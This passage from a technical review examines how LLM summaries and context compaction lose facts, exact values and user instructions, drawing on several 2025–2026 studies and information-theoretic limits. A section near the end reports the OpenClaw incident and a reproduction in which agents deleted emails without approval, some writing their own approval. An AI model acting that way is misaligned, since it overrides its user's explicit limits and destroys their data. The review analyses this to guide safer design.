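The software could group the log by account before any model reads it, instead of cutting it into equal chunks regardless of content. If svc-billing-04 appears in 800 records, as actor or as target, those records take 96,000 tokens and fit into one chunk. A single call would include the permission, the account's usual internet addresses and the change. As with filtering, the software has to match the target field as well as the actor field. Records that name two accounts have to go into both groups, which increases the number of tokens to process.

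Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, cite Ravaut and colleagues for the finding that staged summarising helps with scientific papers and harms summaries in all other domains. They take this as a sign that stages work when they follow meaningful divisions, such as the sections of a paper. Later work often repeats the finding from Ravaut and colleagues in a simplified form.

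The original study draws that conclusion, but its results are more mixed. Ravaut and colleagues selected 225 documents in which the important content starts at least 1,200 words into the text. They cut the documents, which averaged 11,000 tokens, into blocks of about 2,000 tokens. The table shows ROUGE-2 scores for three of the five models. ROUGE-2 measures how many two-word sequences a summary shares with a human-written one.

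| Model | Method | Scientific papers | Medical papers | Government reports | TV transcripts | News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Single pass | 13.0 | 12.8 | 16.2 | 6.1 | 10.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | Merging | 9.6 | 10.3 | 10.3 | 4.3 | 6.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | Single pass | 12.6 | 11.0 | 13.3 | 4.1 | 10.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | Merging | 14.6 | 13.4 | 13.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Mistral-7B | Single pass | 9.3 | 9.6 | 5.9 | 2.2 | 6.4 |
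| Mistral-7B | Merging | 11.7 | 13.7 | 13.4 | 4.8 | 7.4 |

Merging made GPT-3.5 worse in every domain, including both kinds of paper, and made Mistral-7B better in every domain. The model mattered at least as much as the type of text. Llama-2 could read only about 4,000 tokens, so its single pass covered little more than a third of an average document, and merging may have helped just because it let the model read the rest. Each domain also had only 25 to 50 documents, and a correct fact in different words does not raise a ROUGE-2 score.

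Cunningham and colleagues tested the idea about boundaries more directly, on 50 European Parliament debates containing 1,242 speeches. Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, summarised each debate in four ways: in one pass, in one pass with an instruction to give all speakers equal attention, by summarising each speech and merging the results, and with an extra stage between speeches and report. In the extra stage, the model collected the issues, positions, arguments and proposals from all speeches and summarised each group separately.

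To measure what survived, the researchers had another model reconstruct what each speaker had said from the finished summary alone, then scored how close the reconstruction was in meaning to the original speech. In single-pass summaries, most models represented early speakers, late speakers or both better than the others, and the two smallest models omitted many speakers in the middle entirely. GPT-5 showed the weakest bias. The instruction to treat speakers equally did not significantly change the bias.

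Summarising speech by speech did not reliably help either. For the two smallest models, it sharpened the contrast between the middle and the end of the debate. The extra stage with its four groups reduced the bias in all five models. One likely reason is that a model merging speech summaries still reads a long list in speaking order, whereas grouping by theme breaks up that order. This supports grouping a log by account, although the study changed the number of stages and the grouping at the same time.

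The extra stage raised scores for speakers in the middle of a debate but lowered them for the first speaker. According to the fitted curves, Claude Sonnet 4's score rose from about 0.17 to 0.26 for a middle speaker and fell from 0.46 to 0.38 for the first. With GPT-5, the middle speaker's score rose from 0.42 to 0.47 and the first speaker's fell from 0.50 to 0.44. Staging spread the losses more evenly but didn't remove them, and it did little for speakers of languages other than English, whose speeches the Claude models represented less accurately.

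GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, both from 2025, are among the newest models in these comparisons of staged and single-pass summaries. The results are a weak guide to the leading models of late 2026, which may need to summarise in stages only when the text exceeds their context windows.

### Details and long sources

Chances of 0.8 and 0.7 may be too high for a detail such as a single log record. Deng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs*, measured how much of a book's content survives summarising at different levels of detail. They had GPT-4o extract key facts from each 4,000-token passage of 16 novels, which averaged 101,000 tokens. The facts ranged from the passage's theme to supporting points to specific details. They then gave six models a whole novel at a time and had them write summaries in answer to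 814 questions, each about one passage.

| Level of the fact | Recall, questions about meaning | Recall, questions about events |
|---|---|---|
| Theme | 0.76–0.90 | 0.77–0.95 |
| Supporting point | 0.43–0.54 | 0.43–0.64 |
| Specific detail | 0.11–0.27 | 0.15–0.38 |

Each range runs from the weakest model to the strongest. Recall was up to 0.10 lower for details from the middle of a book than for those near its beginning or end. GPT-4o also scored the summaries, and its judgements of whether a summary contained a fact matched those of human experts in 98% of sampled cases. Longer summaries did not have noticeably higher recall. *Rate-distortion Assessment for Hierarchical Content Summarization* (2026) likewise grades summaries with questions at increasing levels of detail.

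In the audit case, "the billing account was active at night" is a theme, and the session number is a detail. The models in Deng and colleagues' test left out most details even though they had a question to guide them. But they had to find one passage in a whole novel, and they are older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A model summarising one chunk of the log has much less to read but often has no precise question, so its recall could be higher or lower than theirs.

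Newer models also fall behind human writers as the source gets longer. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) compared human summaries with those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two open models. One of their five datasets pairs 4,188 research papers with news articles about them. The researchers divided the papers into three equal groups by length. The same five models scored the summaries from 1 to 5, and a model's scores for its own summaries did not count.

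| Human lead over the average model | Shortest third | Middle third | Longest third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| Faithfulness | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Coherence | −0.03 | 0.05 | 0.13 |

The models wrote slightly more coherent summaries of the shortest papers, but not of longer ones. When Liu and colleagues commissioned new human summaries that no model could have seen in training, the human lead in informativeness and faithfulness grew on all five datasets, so familiarity with the published articles doesn't seem to explain that lead.

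The news articles differ from ordinary summaries, though, because journalists add background that is not in the paper. When the researchers checked claims against the paper alone, the human texts scored 0.69 for factual accuracy and the models averaged 0.74. The human lead in informativeness may therefore come partly from added explanation rather than better coverage of the source. The models also summarised each paper in a single pass, so the study does not show whether working in stages would narrow or widen the gap.

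## Why can a summary written in advance miss what a later question needs?

A model that summarises the audit log before anyone asks about the bank details has to predict which records will matter. Better models predict more accurately, but even a perfect summariser would have to leave out some details to keep the summary short. If questions can be about anything in a long log, many will concern details that were left out.

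Chai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *KVMEM*, explain the problem with two histories that produce the same summary. Suppose an administrator lets svc-billing-04 edit payment details on 3 November in one log, and lets a different account do so in another. A model might summarise both logs as "administrators made several hundred routine permission changes". A second model that reads only this summary gets the same input in both cases, so it can't tell which account got the permission, however well it reasons.

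*Quantum Random Access Codes with Shared Randomness* (2008) gives a second argument. A reader who can recover any fact they choose from a non-quantum message can recover all of them, one after another. A summary that could answer every question about 2,000 unrelated facts would therefore have to contain all 2,000.

If a summary omits a detail, further processing of the summary can't recover it, even when a small compressor wrote the summary and a larger model reads it. Information theorists call this rule the data-processing inequality. *Meta-Cognitive Memory Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) makes the same point about agents that work only from a summary.

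### The limit for many facts

Suppose a log contains N independent facts, each equally likely to take any of 2ᵇ values, so recording one takes b bits. A model writes a summary Z of at most B bits. Someone then picks a fact at random and asks for its value.

The summary can't hold more than B bits of information about all the facts together. Because the facts are independent, the amounts it holds about each one (written I) can't add up to more than that total:

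I(X₁; Z) + … + I(X_N; Z) ≤ I(X₁, …, X_N; Z) ≤ B

On average, the summary therefore holds at most B/N bits about each fact.

Fano's inequality turns this shortage into an error rate. Once someone has read the summary, b − I(Xᵢ; Z) bits of uncertainty remain about fact i. Let Pᵢ be the chance that the answer about this fact is wrong. One bit is enough to say whether the answer is right, and when it is wrong, at most b more bits give the true value. The remaining uncertainty can't exceed the sum of the two:

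b − I(Xᵢ; Z) ≤ 1 + b × Pᵢ

Solving for Pᵢ and averaging over all N facts gives

average error ≥ 1 − (B/N + 1)/b

For example, suppose the facts are the times of 2,000 unrelated events in November. Recording each time to within 2.5 seconds takes 20 bits, so all the times take 40,000 bits. If the summary has only 10,000 bits, or 5 per event, then on average at least 70% of the answers are wrong (1 − (5 + 1)/20 = 0.7), whichever model writes or reads the summary.

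A simple strategy shows that this figure is plausible. The summary could store 500 of the times in full, since 500 × 20 = 10,000. It would then answer 25% of the questions correctly and have a one-in-a-million chance on each of the others. Its 75% error rate is slightly above the minimum.

### Can a cleverer code do better?

Encoding facts jointly can give more correct answers than storing some of them exactly and guessing the rest. Suppose there are seven yes/no facts and four bits of storage. Storing four facts and guessing the other three gives 5.5 correct answers on average, or 79%. A Hamming code instead uses a list of 16 patterns of seven yes/no answers, chosen so that each of the 128 possible patterns differs from one on the list in at most one place. The four bits identify the listed pattern nearest to the facts, so at most one of the seven answers is wrong, and 87.5% are correct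 on average. *Random Access Codes* (2026) proves that no code of this size has a better average.

The gain is much smaller for 20-bit facts. An exact version of Fano's inequality puts the minimum error at 70.6%, so an ideal code could correctly answer only about 587 of the 2,000 questions, compared with 500 for the simple strategy. Each answer would have the same 29% chance of being right, with no sign of which ones were. A summary with 500 complete facts is more useful to an investigator because the model can detect when the requested fact is missing.

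The simple formula sets no limit for yes/no facts, because its allowance of one bit is as large as the fact itself. Ambainis, Nayak and colleagues, in *Dense Quantum Coding and a Lower Bound for 1-way Quantum Automata*, prove a sharper result for this case. To recover any one of m such facts with probability p, an ordinary message needs at least (1 − H(p)) × m bits, where

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

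They also show that some codes need only slightly more than this minimum number of bits. With 500 bits for 2,000 yes/no facts, the chance p of recovering any given fact correctly can be at most about 78.5%. Storing 500 of the answers and guessing the rest would give the right answer 62.5% of the time.

### Is the price of not knowing the question its entropy?

Colaco and Lahjouji (2026), in *What to Keep, What to Forget*, offer a more general limit. They survey methods for shrinking what a model remembers, from its internal cache to an agent's notes, and treat them all as one problem in rate-distortion theory. This theory studies the trade-off between the size of a compressed version (the rate) and the harm that compression does (the distortion). Their goal is the lowest expected loss on later questions with a memory of at most B bits, and they derive a minimum error rate:

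error ≥ (H(Y | Q) − B − 1) / log₂ |𝒴|

Here H(Y | Q) is the uncertainty about the answer Y for someone who knows the question Q but not the data, and |𝒴| is the number of possible answers. The limit applies when B is smaller than the amount of information the question requires. For a single fact of b bits, it is the same as the formula above with N = 1.

The formula is correct, but it sets no limit in the example with 2,000 events, because the answer has 20 bits and the summary has 10,000, which makes the result negative. The formula counts the whole summary as if it were about the one fact requested. It applies equally to a summary written after the question is known, so it can't show how much is lost by not knowing the question. Replacing B with the 5 bits that the summary holds about an average fact gives 70% again.

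Colaco and Lahjouji write that a summary made in advance has an effective budget of roughly B − H(Q) for each question, where H(Q) is the entropy of the question, a measure of how unpredictable it is. They call H(Q) "the precise price of not knowing the query". They give no derivation for this claim, and the many-facts example contradicts it. With 2,000 equally likely questions, H(Q) is log₂ 2,000, or about 11 bits. That would leave 9,989 of the 10,000 bits for an answer that needs only 20, which should be enough to avoid errors, yet at least 70% of the answers are wrong. A summary that always gives the right answer needs 20 bits if the model writes it after seeing the question and 40,000 if it writes it before, so not knowing the question adds 39,980 bits rather than 11.

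*The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a smaller example that leads to the same conclusion. Suppose a question will ask about one of eight independent yes/no facts. A summary written before the question is known needs eight bits, while one written afterwards needs one bit. The difference is seven bits, but the entropy of the question is three bits. Giving each question several names would raise that entropy without changing how much the summary has to store.

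H(Q) can also overestimate the penalty for summarising before the question is known. If all 2,000 questions had the same 20-bit answer, a summary written in advance would need only 20 bits and there would be no penalty, although the entropy would still be 11 bits. The penalty depends on how much separate information the possible answers contain, whereas the 11 bits measure the length of a message that tells the summariser which fact to keep. Colaco and Lahjouji are right that deciding too early carries a penalty, but their formula can greatly understate it.

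### Repetition, predictable questions and gist

The 70% figure is based on the assumptions that the facts are independent, that each fact's values are equally likely, and that the question is equally likely to concern any fact. Real data usually breaks these assumptions in ways that help the summary.

Much external data is repetitive. If nearly every record in the audit log has the status "ok", a sentence listing the few exceptions gives the status of all 60,000 records. The same bits then carry information about many facts, and the average per fact can exceed B/N. Colaco and Lahjouji use this to explain why practical methods often shrink prompts about twentyfold, far more than worst-case theory suggests. They add that no theory yet predicts how far a given task will compress. Repetition doesn't help with random values such as the session number 9f3c-71ab, whose eight hexadecimal digits take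 32 bits.

Summaries also work better when the questions are predictable. If 90% of the questions concern 500 known facts, storing those facts is enough to answer at least 90% of the questions. A company that always asks about failed logins can have every summary list them. This approach helps preserve the permission record of 3 November only if someone thinks to ask for permission changes before the model writes the summary.

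Many answers need only the gist. If people ask only for the day of each event, each answer is one of 30 days and takes about 4.9 bits. The days of all 2,000 events take about 9,800 bits, so they fit in the 10,000-bit summary that lost most of the exact times. *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026) builds a theory of memory on this idea, in which two histories can share a memory state if merging them doesn't make the agent's decisions worse. The limit also fits Deng and colleagues' results on novels, where summaries kept most themes and lost most details.

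### Compressing after the question is known

A summary written for general use is query-agnostic, like LLMLingua's shortened prompts, so it has to serve many possible questions. Query-aware compression, as in Squeez and SWE-Pruner, avoids this problem because it runs after the actual question is known.

Nagle, Girish and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Compression*, calculated the best result that any compressor could achieve at a given length, both with access to the question (query-aware) and without it (query-agnostic). Their first test used strings of four to ten binary digits and seven questions, such as how many 1s a string contained. The only practical method that beat the best possible query-agnostic compressor was query-aware and also varied how much it kept from prompt to prompt.

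The researchers then tried ten English texts of at most 15 tokens, with four questions each. An ideal compressor that saw the question could remove roughly 70% of the tokens and still get better answers than the full text gave, while one that didn't see the question could remove roughly 40%. The researchers found these ideal versions by trying every possible deletion and comparing the answers with the correct ones. A real compressor can't do this, and the existing methods fell far short of the ideal.

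Knowing the question made little difference in one of the binary tests. Each digit had a 90% chance of repeating the one before, and the answer depended on where the digit changed. Those changes were also the hardest to predict, so methods that kept hard-to-predict tokens did well without seeing the question.

Lin and colleagues compared the two approaches on 3,075 questions about long conversations. A model wrote a summary of at most 4,096 bytes (roughly 1,000 tokens) without knowing the questions. For each question, a keyword search selected passages totalling up to 4,096 bytes from the original conversation. Two models then answered from the summary, the passages, both, or the full conversation. Each dataset has its own scoring method, so scores are comparable only within a dataset.

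| Dataset | Model | Full history | Summary written before | Passages chosen after | Summary and passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | DeepSeek Flash | 0.535 | 0.397 | 0.524 | 0.552 |
| LoCoMo | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.538 | 0.446 | 0.556 | 0.590 |
| LongMemEval-S | DeepSeek Flash | 0.668 | 0.388 | 0.410 | 0.598 |
| LongMemEval-S | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.662 | 0.450 | 0.418 | 0.642 |
| PersonaMem | DeepSeek Flash | 0.626 | 0.581 | 0.569 | 0.596 |
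| PersonaMem | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.593 | 0.559 | 0.503 | 0.598 |

The passages were clearly better than the summary on LoCoMo, about equal on LongMemEval-S and slightly worse on PersonaMem, which asks about users' changing preferences. Knowing the question helps only if the selector can use it, and a keyword search misses evidence worded differently from the question. It also copies whole turns of conversation, which takes more space than summarising them. Using the passages and the summary together gave higher scores than either alone in every row, but doubled the space.

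If summarising waits until the question is known, a model may have to read the data again for each question. In LoCoMo, ten summaries served 1,986 questions, so writing them added only about 158 input tokens per question. LongMemEval-S has one question per history, and writing a summary there used about as many tokens as reading the full history once. Reading the full audit log costs about $58 per question, which can be avoided if a program or keyword search selects what the model reads.

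An agent's question also changes as it works. A summary focused on who changed the bank details may not show who gave svc-billing-04 its permission, because it was written without that later question in mind.

### Keeping the original

The limit applies only when the model has nothing but the summary. If the log stays in a file that the agent can search, the summary doesn't have to contain the answers, but it can still show where to look. In an example from Lin and colleagues, one of N storage locations holds the answer, and the agent can recognise the right location only by reading it. Finding it takes (N + 1)/2 reads on average, or about 1,000 for 2,000 locations. An 11-bit note giving the location's number reduces this to one read, even though the answer can't be inferred from the number. A summary of the audit log could likewise state that records 4,001 to 6,000 cover 3 November. Colaco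 and Lahjouji's small experiment with repeated compaction also favoured keeping the original.

Access to the original helps less when the answer depends on all of it. *Pre-Query Retention with Bounded Bit and Word Retrieval* (Singh and Singh, 2026) studies a reader who has a summary and may also look up R bits of an n-bit archive for each question. If the reader must answer every possible yes/no question about the archive, the summary still needs nearly n − R bits. For an archive of a million bits and 1,000 one-bit lookups per question, that is almost 999,000 bits.

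This requirement is extreme because nobody would ask most of those questions, and Singh and Singh note that a restricted set of questions can need far less. A question about one known record needs a single lookup and no summary. But if the company asks whether an administrator made more permission changes in November than any other, and no summary recorded the counts, a few lookups can't answer the question. The agent has to go through the whole log again, preferably with a program that counts the records outside the context window.

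## What do summaries lose in practice?

Because summaries have a size limit, they must lose details from long sources. In tests on agents, models often lost facts that the source stated only once, exact values, and users' instructions about how to do a task. An investigation of the audit log depends on all three. The permission record appears once, the session number is an exact value, and the company may have told the agent not to lock any account without approval.

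### How many facts survive

In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarise 2,000 invented facts about drugs, each stating how strongly a numbered compound acts on a numbered target. The summary cut 111,000 characters to about 3,000. The researchers then tested the model on 20 of the facts. It answered 8 correctly and replied that it did not have the information for the other 12. With the full list in its prompt, the model had answered nearly every question correctly on lists of up to 7,000 facts, so the losses came from the summary.

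The test used only one summary and 20 questions, so the true share of surviving facts could be anywhere from about 22% to 61%, and wrong answers could still make up as many as one in seven. The 40% survival rate also looks too high. If it held for the whole list, the summary would contain 800 facts in 3,000 characters, or fewer than four characters per fact. That is barely enough for the measured value and leaves no room for the compound or the target.

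A second test in the same study, with four models and several compression ratios, gave much lower scores. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Compression ratio | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no compression) | 100 | 100 | 95 | 100 |
| 2 | 25 | 10 | 80 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 20 | 45 | 20 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| 20 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

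Zahn and Chana do not explain why Sonnet 4.5 kept 40% of the facts at a ratio of 36.7 in one test and none at a ratio of 5 in the other. All the scores are multiples of 5%, so each is probably based on about 20 questions. Copying the list word for word until the space runs out would answer about 50% of the questions at a ratio of 2, 20% at 5, 10% at 10 and 5% at 20. Only Opus ever beat those scores. The other models seem to have described the list in general terms when they could have copied part of it.

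Colaco and Lahjouji tested repeated summaries on an even smaller scale. A 1.5-billion-parameter model read a long document in chunks that contained twelve facts in total. In one version, the model regularly replaced its working memory with a new summary. In the other, the software kept every chunk and fetched the relevant one for each question. Recall was between 0.33 and 0.56 with summaries, and lowest when the model summarised most often. It stayed near 0.95 when the original chunks were available. A single fact changes a run's recall by about 0.08, and a model this small is a poor guide to how leading models would perform. The second version was also bound to do better because it kept the whole text, though not necessarily by this much.

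Zahn and Chana's test of project decisions is stronger evidence on repeated compaction, because they ran it five times. They scattered 20 decisions through an 88-turn conversation, mentioning each once. Examples included using Python 3.11 rather than 3.12, and retrying a failed request seven times rather than the usual three. After one compaction, 91% of the decisions were still correct, 9% were partly correct and none were lost. After a second, 62% were correct and 37% were lost. After a third, 46% were correct and 53% were lost.

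A lost decision is harder to notice than a lost measurement. When someone asks for a missing measurement, the model can report that it is missing. Nobody asks an agent for the retry limit while it is writing code, so it uses a common default such as three, and the code looks normal. Zahn and Chana chose only decisions that differ from common practice, so a model couldn't get them right by guessing. They also propose a database of separate facts as an alternative to summaries, which gives them an interest in showing that summaries fail.

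### Two summaries of the same text

Chance also affects what a summary keeps. In *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving*, Cim, Topcu and colleagues (2026) had four open models summarise the same history ten times with the same prompt. They measured how much the summaries varied in length (the standard deviation as a percentage of the average) and how similar they were in meaning (the cosine similarity between their embeddings, where 1 means identical).

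| Model | Length variation, 4,000 tokens | Length variation, 96,000 tokens | Similarity, 4,000 tokens | Similarity, 96,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 24.5% | 42.9% | 0.777 | 0.624 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 19.8% | 68.6% | 0.825 | 0.619 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.1% | 84.5% | 0.652 | 0.472 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 24.4% | 171.6% | 0.729 | 0.491 |

All four models were less consistent with the longer history, although consistency didn't fall steadily at the lengths in between. Llama-3.3-70B varied by only 26.4% at 64,000 tokens, so one or two extremely long summaries probably explain its 171.6%. The similarity score also falls when two summaries present the same facts in different words, so it doesn't measure how many facts are missing. Still, an agent that summarises a chunk of the audit log could mention the permission record in one run and leave it out in the next.

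The length of the models' summaries also depended only weakly on the length of the input. On average, summaries were 981 tokens long for an input of 2,048 tokens (48% of the original) and 3,015 for an input of 98,304 (3%). Asking for a "very detailed" summary instead of a "concise" one hardly changed this. Cim and colleagues suspect that the models learned a typical summary length from their training examples, which are often half a page to a page long.

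A developer who wants more detail may therefore do better to ask for more summaries than for a longer one. Cim and colleagues propose dividing the history into blocks and making one call per block, in parallel. In each call, the model reads everything up to the end of the block but summarises only that block, and the results are joined without being summarised again. At the average lengths they measured, 25 blocks of about 4,000 tokens each would give roughly 27,000 tokens of summary, compared with 3,000 for a single call on the same text. This leaves much more room for details but frees less of the context window.

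### Instructions that disappear

The project decisions in Zahn and Chana's test were mentioned in passing, but models also lose direct instructions from users. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied what they call side constraints, such as "Show me every email before you send it". These instructions limit how the model may pursue a task without changing the task's goal, and they stay in force until the user changes or withdraws them.

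Their test suite, ConPact, uses 15 such instructions, three of each of five types. The types cover the actions a model may take, the information it may pass on, the process it must follow, its choice between equally good options, and the form of its answers. The researchers added each instruction to the first user message of 50 long histories from each of three sources: records of a tool-using agent, research sessions in which an agent searched the web, and ordinary chats. This gave 750 cases per source. Most histories had about 100,000 tokens.

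A compactor (the model or program that shortens the history) then replaced each history with a short version, and GPT-5.4 judged whether the instruction was still there. A person judged 50 of the same cases without seeing GPT-5.4's verdicts and agreed with it on all of them. The table shows the percentage of instructions that survived. "Anthropic" and "Pi" are published summarisation prompts, and OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, uses the Pi prompt.

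| Compactor | Tool-using agent | Research sessions | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last five turns only | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LLMLingua-2 (deletes tokens) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, Anthropic | 12.5 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, Anthropic | 2.1 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic | 18.5 | 8.4 | 1.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi | 36.3 | 19.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic | 53.7 | 26.0 | 28.3 |
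| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi | 88.4 | 98.0 | 6.7 |

The study's headline result of 17% is the average of the 24 figures, and it depends heavily on the choice of compactors. GPT-5.4-mini kept 50% of the instructions on average, while the others averaged 6%. Keeping only the last five turns was almost certain to fail because the instruction was in the first message. GPT-5.4-mini had a harder task than the rest, with histories of 220,000 tokens, though the researchers tested it on only 300 cases per source. They tested none of the leading models of late 2026, which may do better.

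The prompt made a large difference. Pi's prompt has a section for the user's constraints and preferences, while Anthropic's asks for the current state, next steps and anything else that would help the model continue. In research sessions, GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% of the instructions with Pi's prompt and 26% with Anthropic's. In chats, however, it did worse with Pi's prompt. Each chat history joined about 128 separate conversations, with the instruction in the first, so a model could easily take the instruction as part of a conversation that had ended, even though it began with "For the rest of this session".

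Lack of space doesn't explain the losses. At 100,000 tokens, the open models' summaries averaged between about 350 and 860 tokens, and any of the 15 instructions would have fitted into one more sentence. The models used the space for progress and next steps. The compactors shortened the histories 182-fold on average, whereas the median compaction in GitHub Copilot leaves more than a quarter of the prompt. ConPact therefore probably overstates the loss in products that shorten histories less.

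Other conditions in the study show which instructions are most at risk:

- **Length of the history.** With only 10,000 tokens of agent history, the best compactors kept about 90% of the instructions.
- **Position.** In the tool-using agent's histories, gpt-oss-120b with Pi's prompt kept 36% of the instructions from the first user message, 57% from the middle one and 80% from the last.
- **Emphasis.** In the same histories, gpt-oss-120b with Anthropic's prompt kept 9.1% of plainly worded instructions. Calling the instruction an important constraint raised this to 22.0%.
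- **Repetition.** Repeating an instruction up to ten times helped a lot, but the benefit levelled off at around 30 repetitions.
- **Type.** Instructions about process, such as searching the web before every answer, survived least often. Preferences, such as using metric units, tended to survive most often, but the best average for any type was only 36%.

The researchers also tested 126 instructions that occurred naturally in reports of software problems, using the records of agents that had worked on those problems. One report, for example, told the reader to ignore errors about failing to send tracing information. No compactor kept more than 28.6% of these instructions, but this test did not include GPT-5.4-mini. Keeping the last five turns preserved 17.5%, much more than in the main test, because some agents had repeated the instruction while they worked.

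### A separate list of instructions

An instruction 100,000 tokens back in the context can have only a weak effect, even before compaction removes it. Wang and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b a choice between two responses, one of which obeyed the instruction. In the tool-using agent's histories, the model chose that response 46.1% of the time without any instruction and 65.1% of the time with the full history that contained it. After the open models and simple programs compacted the history, the rate was between 48.4% and 60.7%. It rose to at least 95.7% when the researchers added the instruction after the summary, directly before the question.

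The proposed remedy deals with both problems. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, checks each user message as it arrives for an instruction that should still apply several turns later, and records any it finds in one sentence. The software keeps these sentences in a separate register and adds them after every summary. The register preserved 93.7% of the instructions in the tool-using agent's histories, 95.1% in research sessions and 90.3% in chats. Obedience rose to between 93.4% and 96.3%.

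Asking the summarising model to preserve all lasting instructions helped much less. In chats, this raised the share that survived from 1.3% to 24.8% with gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% with Qwen3. The register's task is easier because its model reads one message at a time and no later summary can remove its entries.

As Wang and colleagues describe the register, however, the model adds new instructions and skips duplicates but has no step for deleting an instruction that the user later withdraws. It also reads only the user's messages, so it would miss a rule in a company document that the agent opens. Their results cover the 15 prepared instructions but not the 126 natural ones, which may be harder to recognise.

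### The OpenClaw inbox incident

Wang and colleagues cite a real case as their motivation. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent deleted emails from the inbox of Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research for superintelligence at Meta, although she had told it to confirm before acting (Fortune, 2026). According to Tom's Hardware, the agent was archiving old mail from other accounts when Yue asked it to check this inbox too and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". When it began deleting emails, she ordered it to stop twice, in different words, then ran to the host computer to shut it down.

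Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, whereas AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes an attempt to delete them. Yue's explanation is that the agent lost the instruction when it compacted its context. This is plausible, but a single case can't show whether the agent would have obeyed the instruction if it had still been there.

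Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce the failure. They gave an agent running on gpt-oss-120b an inbox of 460 emails, about 157,000 tokens, and asked it to suggest deletions but not to act until told to. When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the software compacted it once with OpenClaw's prompt. A scripted user then wrote "Keep going", "Continue" or something similar, but never approved a deletion. They produced 20 summaries and continued from each with five different phrases, giving 100 sessions.

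The agent deleted emails in none of the 100 sessions before compaction and in 30 afterwards. The instruction was missing from the summary in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of these (37%). It deleted emails in 2 of the 25 sessions (8%) where the summary included the instruction. When the scripted user repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, deletions fell from 30 sessions to 13. In some of the 13, the agent wrote its own approval, or asked for confirmation and deleted an email at the same time.

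The effective sample is smaller than 100 because the sessions share 20 histories and 20 summaries. The result before compaction is effectively zero out of 20, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. The sessions after compaction also cover a later stage of the task, when an agent that has listed most of the inbox may be more inclined to act, and the experiment includes no agent that reached this stage with its full history. But the drop from 30 to 13 came from adding only the reminder to the same histories and summaries, so the missing instruction clearly contributed.

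The 13 remaining sessions show that a reminder in the prompt isn't enough to prevent damaging actions. The test's delete command ran as soon as the agent called it. If the software had required the user to click to confirm each deletion, the agent could have forgotten the instruction without deleting any emails. The company in the audit example could prevent hasty account locks in the same way.

### Why exact values are fragile

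Exact values such as the session number 9f3c-71ab are easily lost in a summary because they have only one correct form and the summary reads just as well without them. Rounding 4,318.72 to "about 4,300" carries a similar risk, since the rounded amount is accurate enough for most readers but useless for finding the matching payment.

Small copying errors are also hard to detect. If "acct_88213" becomes "acct_88231", the result still looks like an account number and may belong to another customer. Summaries also lose detail when they combine facts. Zahn and Chana describe a summary that calls a cancer drug effective against several related proteins. This may be correct, but it omits the measurements that show how strongly the drug acts on each one.

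He and colleagues measured what happens when a compressor treats exact values like any other text. Their method normally compresses everything except file paths, identifiers and numbers. On AppWorld, a test in which an agent completes tasks in simulated apps, Qwen3.5-9B solved 32.14% of the tasks without compression and 33.33% with it. When the researchers switched off the protection for exact values, the rate fell to 20.83% and the agent wrote 27% more tokens than it had without compression. The researchers attribute the extra tokens to longer attempts to recover from failed actions.

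### Compression into vectors instead of words

He and colleagues' method produces soft tokens instead of a written summary. A language model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and works with these vectors from then on. Software can therefore combine the vectors of many tokens into a single vector, called a soft token, that doesn't correspond to any word.

A vector can in principle carry much more information than a token of text. A token from a vocabulary of 150,000 carries at most about 17 bits. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tools Need Not Speak in Text*, give the capacity of m vectors as

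m × d × log₂ B bits

where d is the number of usable values in each vector and B is the number of levels the model can tell apart for each value. With 2,000 usable values and two levels, a single vector could carry 2,000 bits. This is an upper limit, because the compressor also has to encode the information and the agent has to be able to read it.

He and colleagues combine only content that the model seems to have absorbed already. They use models in which some layers keep a running memory of the text. For each token, the method compares the vector v that the layer would store with the vector v̂ that the memory already predicts:

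novelty = size of (v − v̂) / size of v

If the novelty is low, the method checks at the end of the tool output whether the memory still holds the information. It then groups the tokens that pass both checks and replaces each group with one average vector. It keeps exact values as ordinary tokens, although its rules for recognising them can miss some.

The vectors contributed little to accuracy. When the researchers deleted the selected tokens instead of averaging them, the agent still solved 32.74% of the tasks, compared with 33.33% for the full method. Choosing the right tokens and protecting exact values mattered more. In the same test, an agent using a different soft-token method, LCLM, solved only 6.55% of the tasks, so turning text into vectors doesn't by itself preserve the necessary details.

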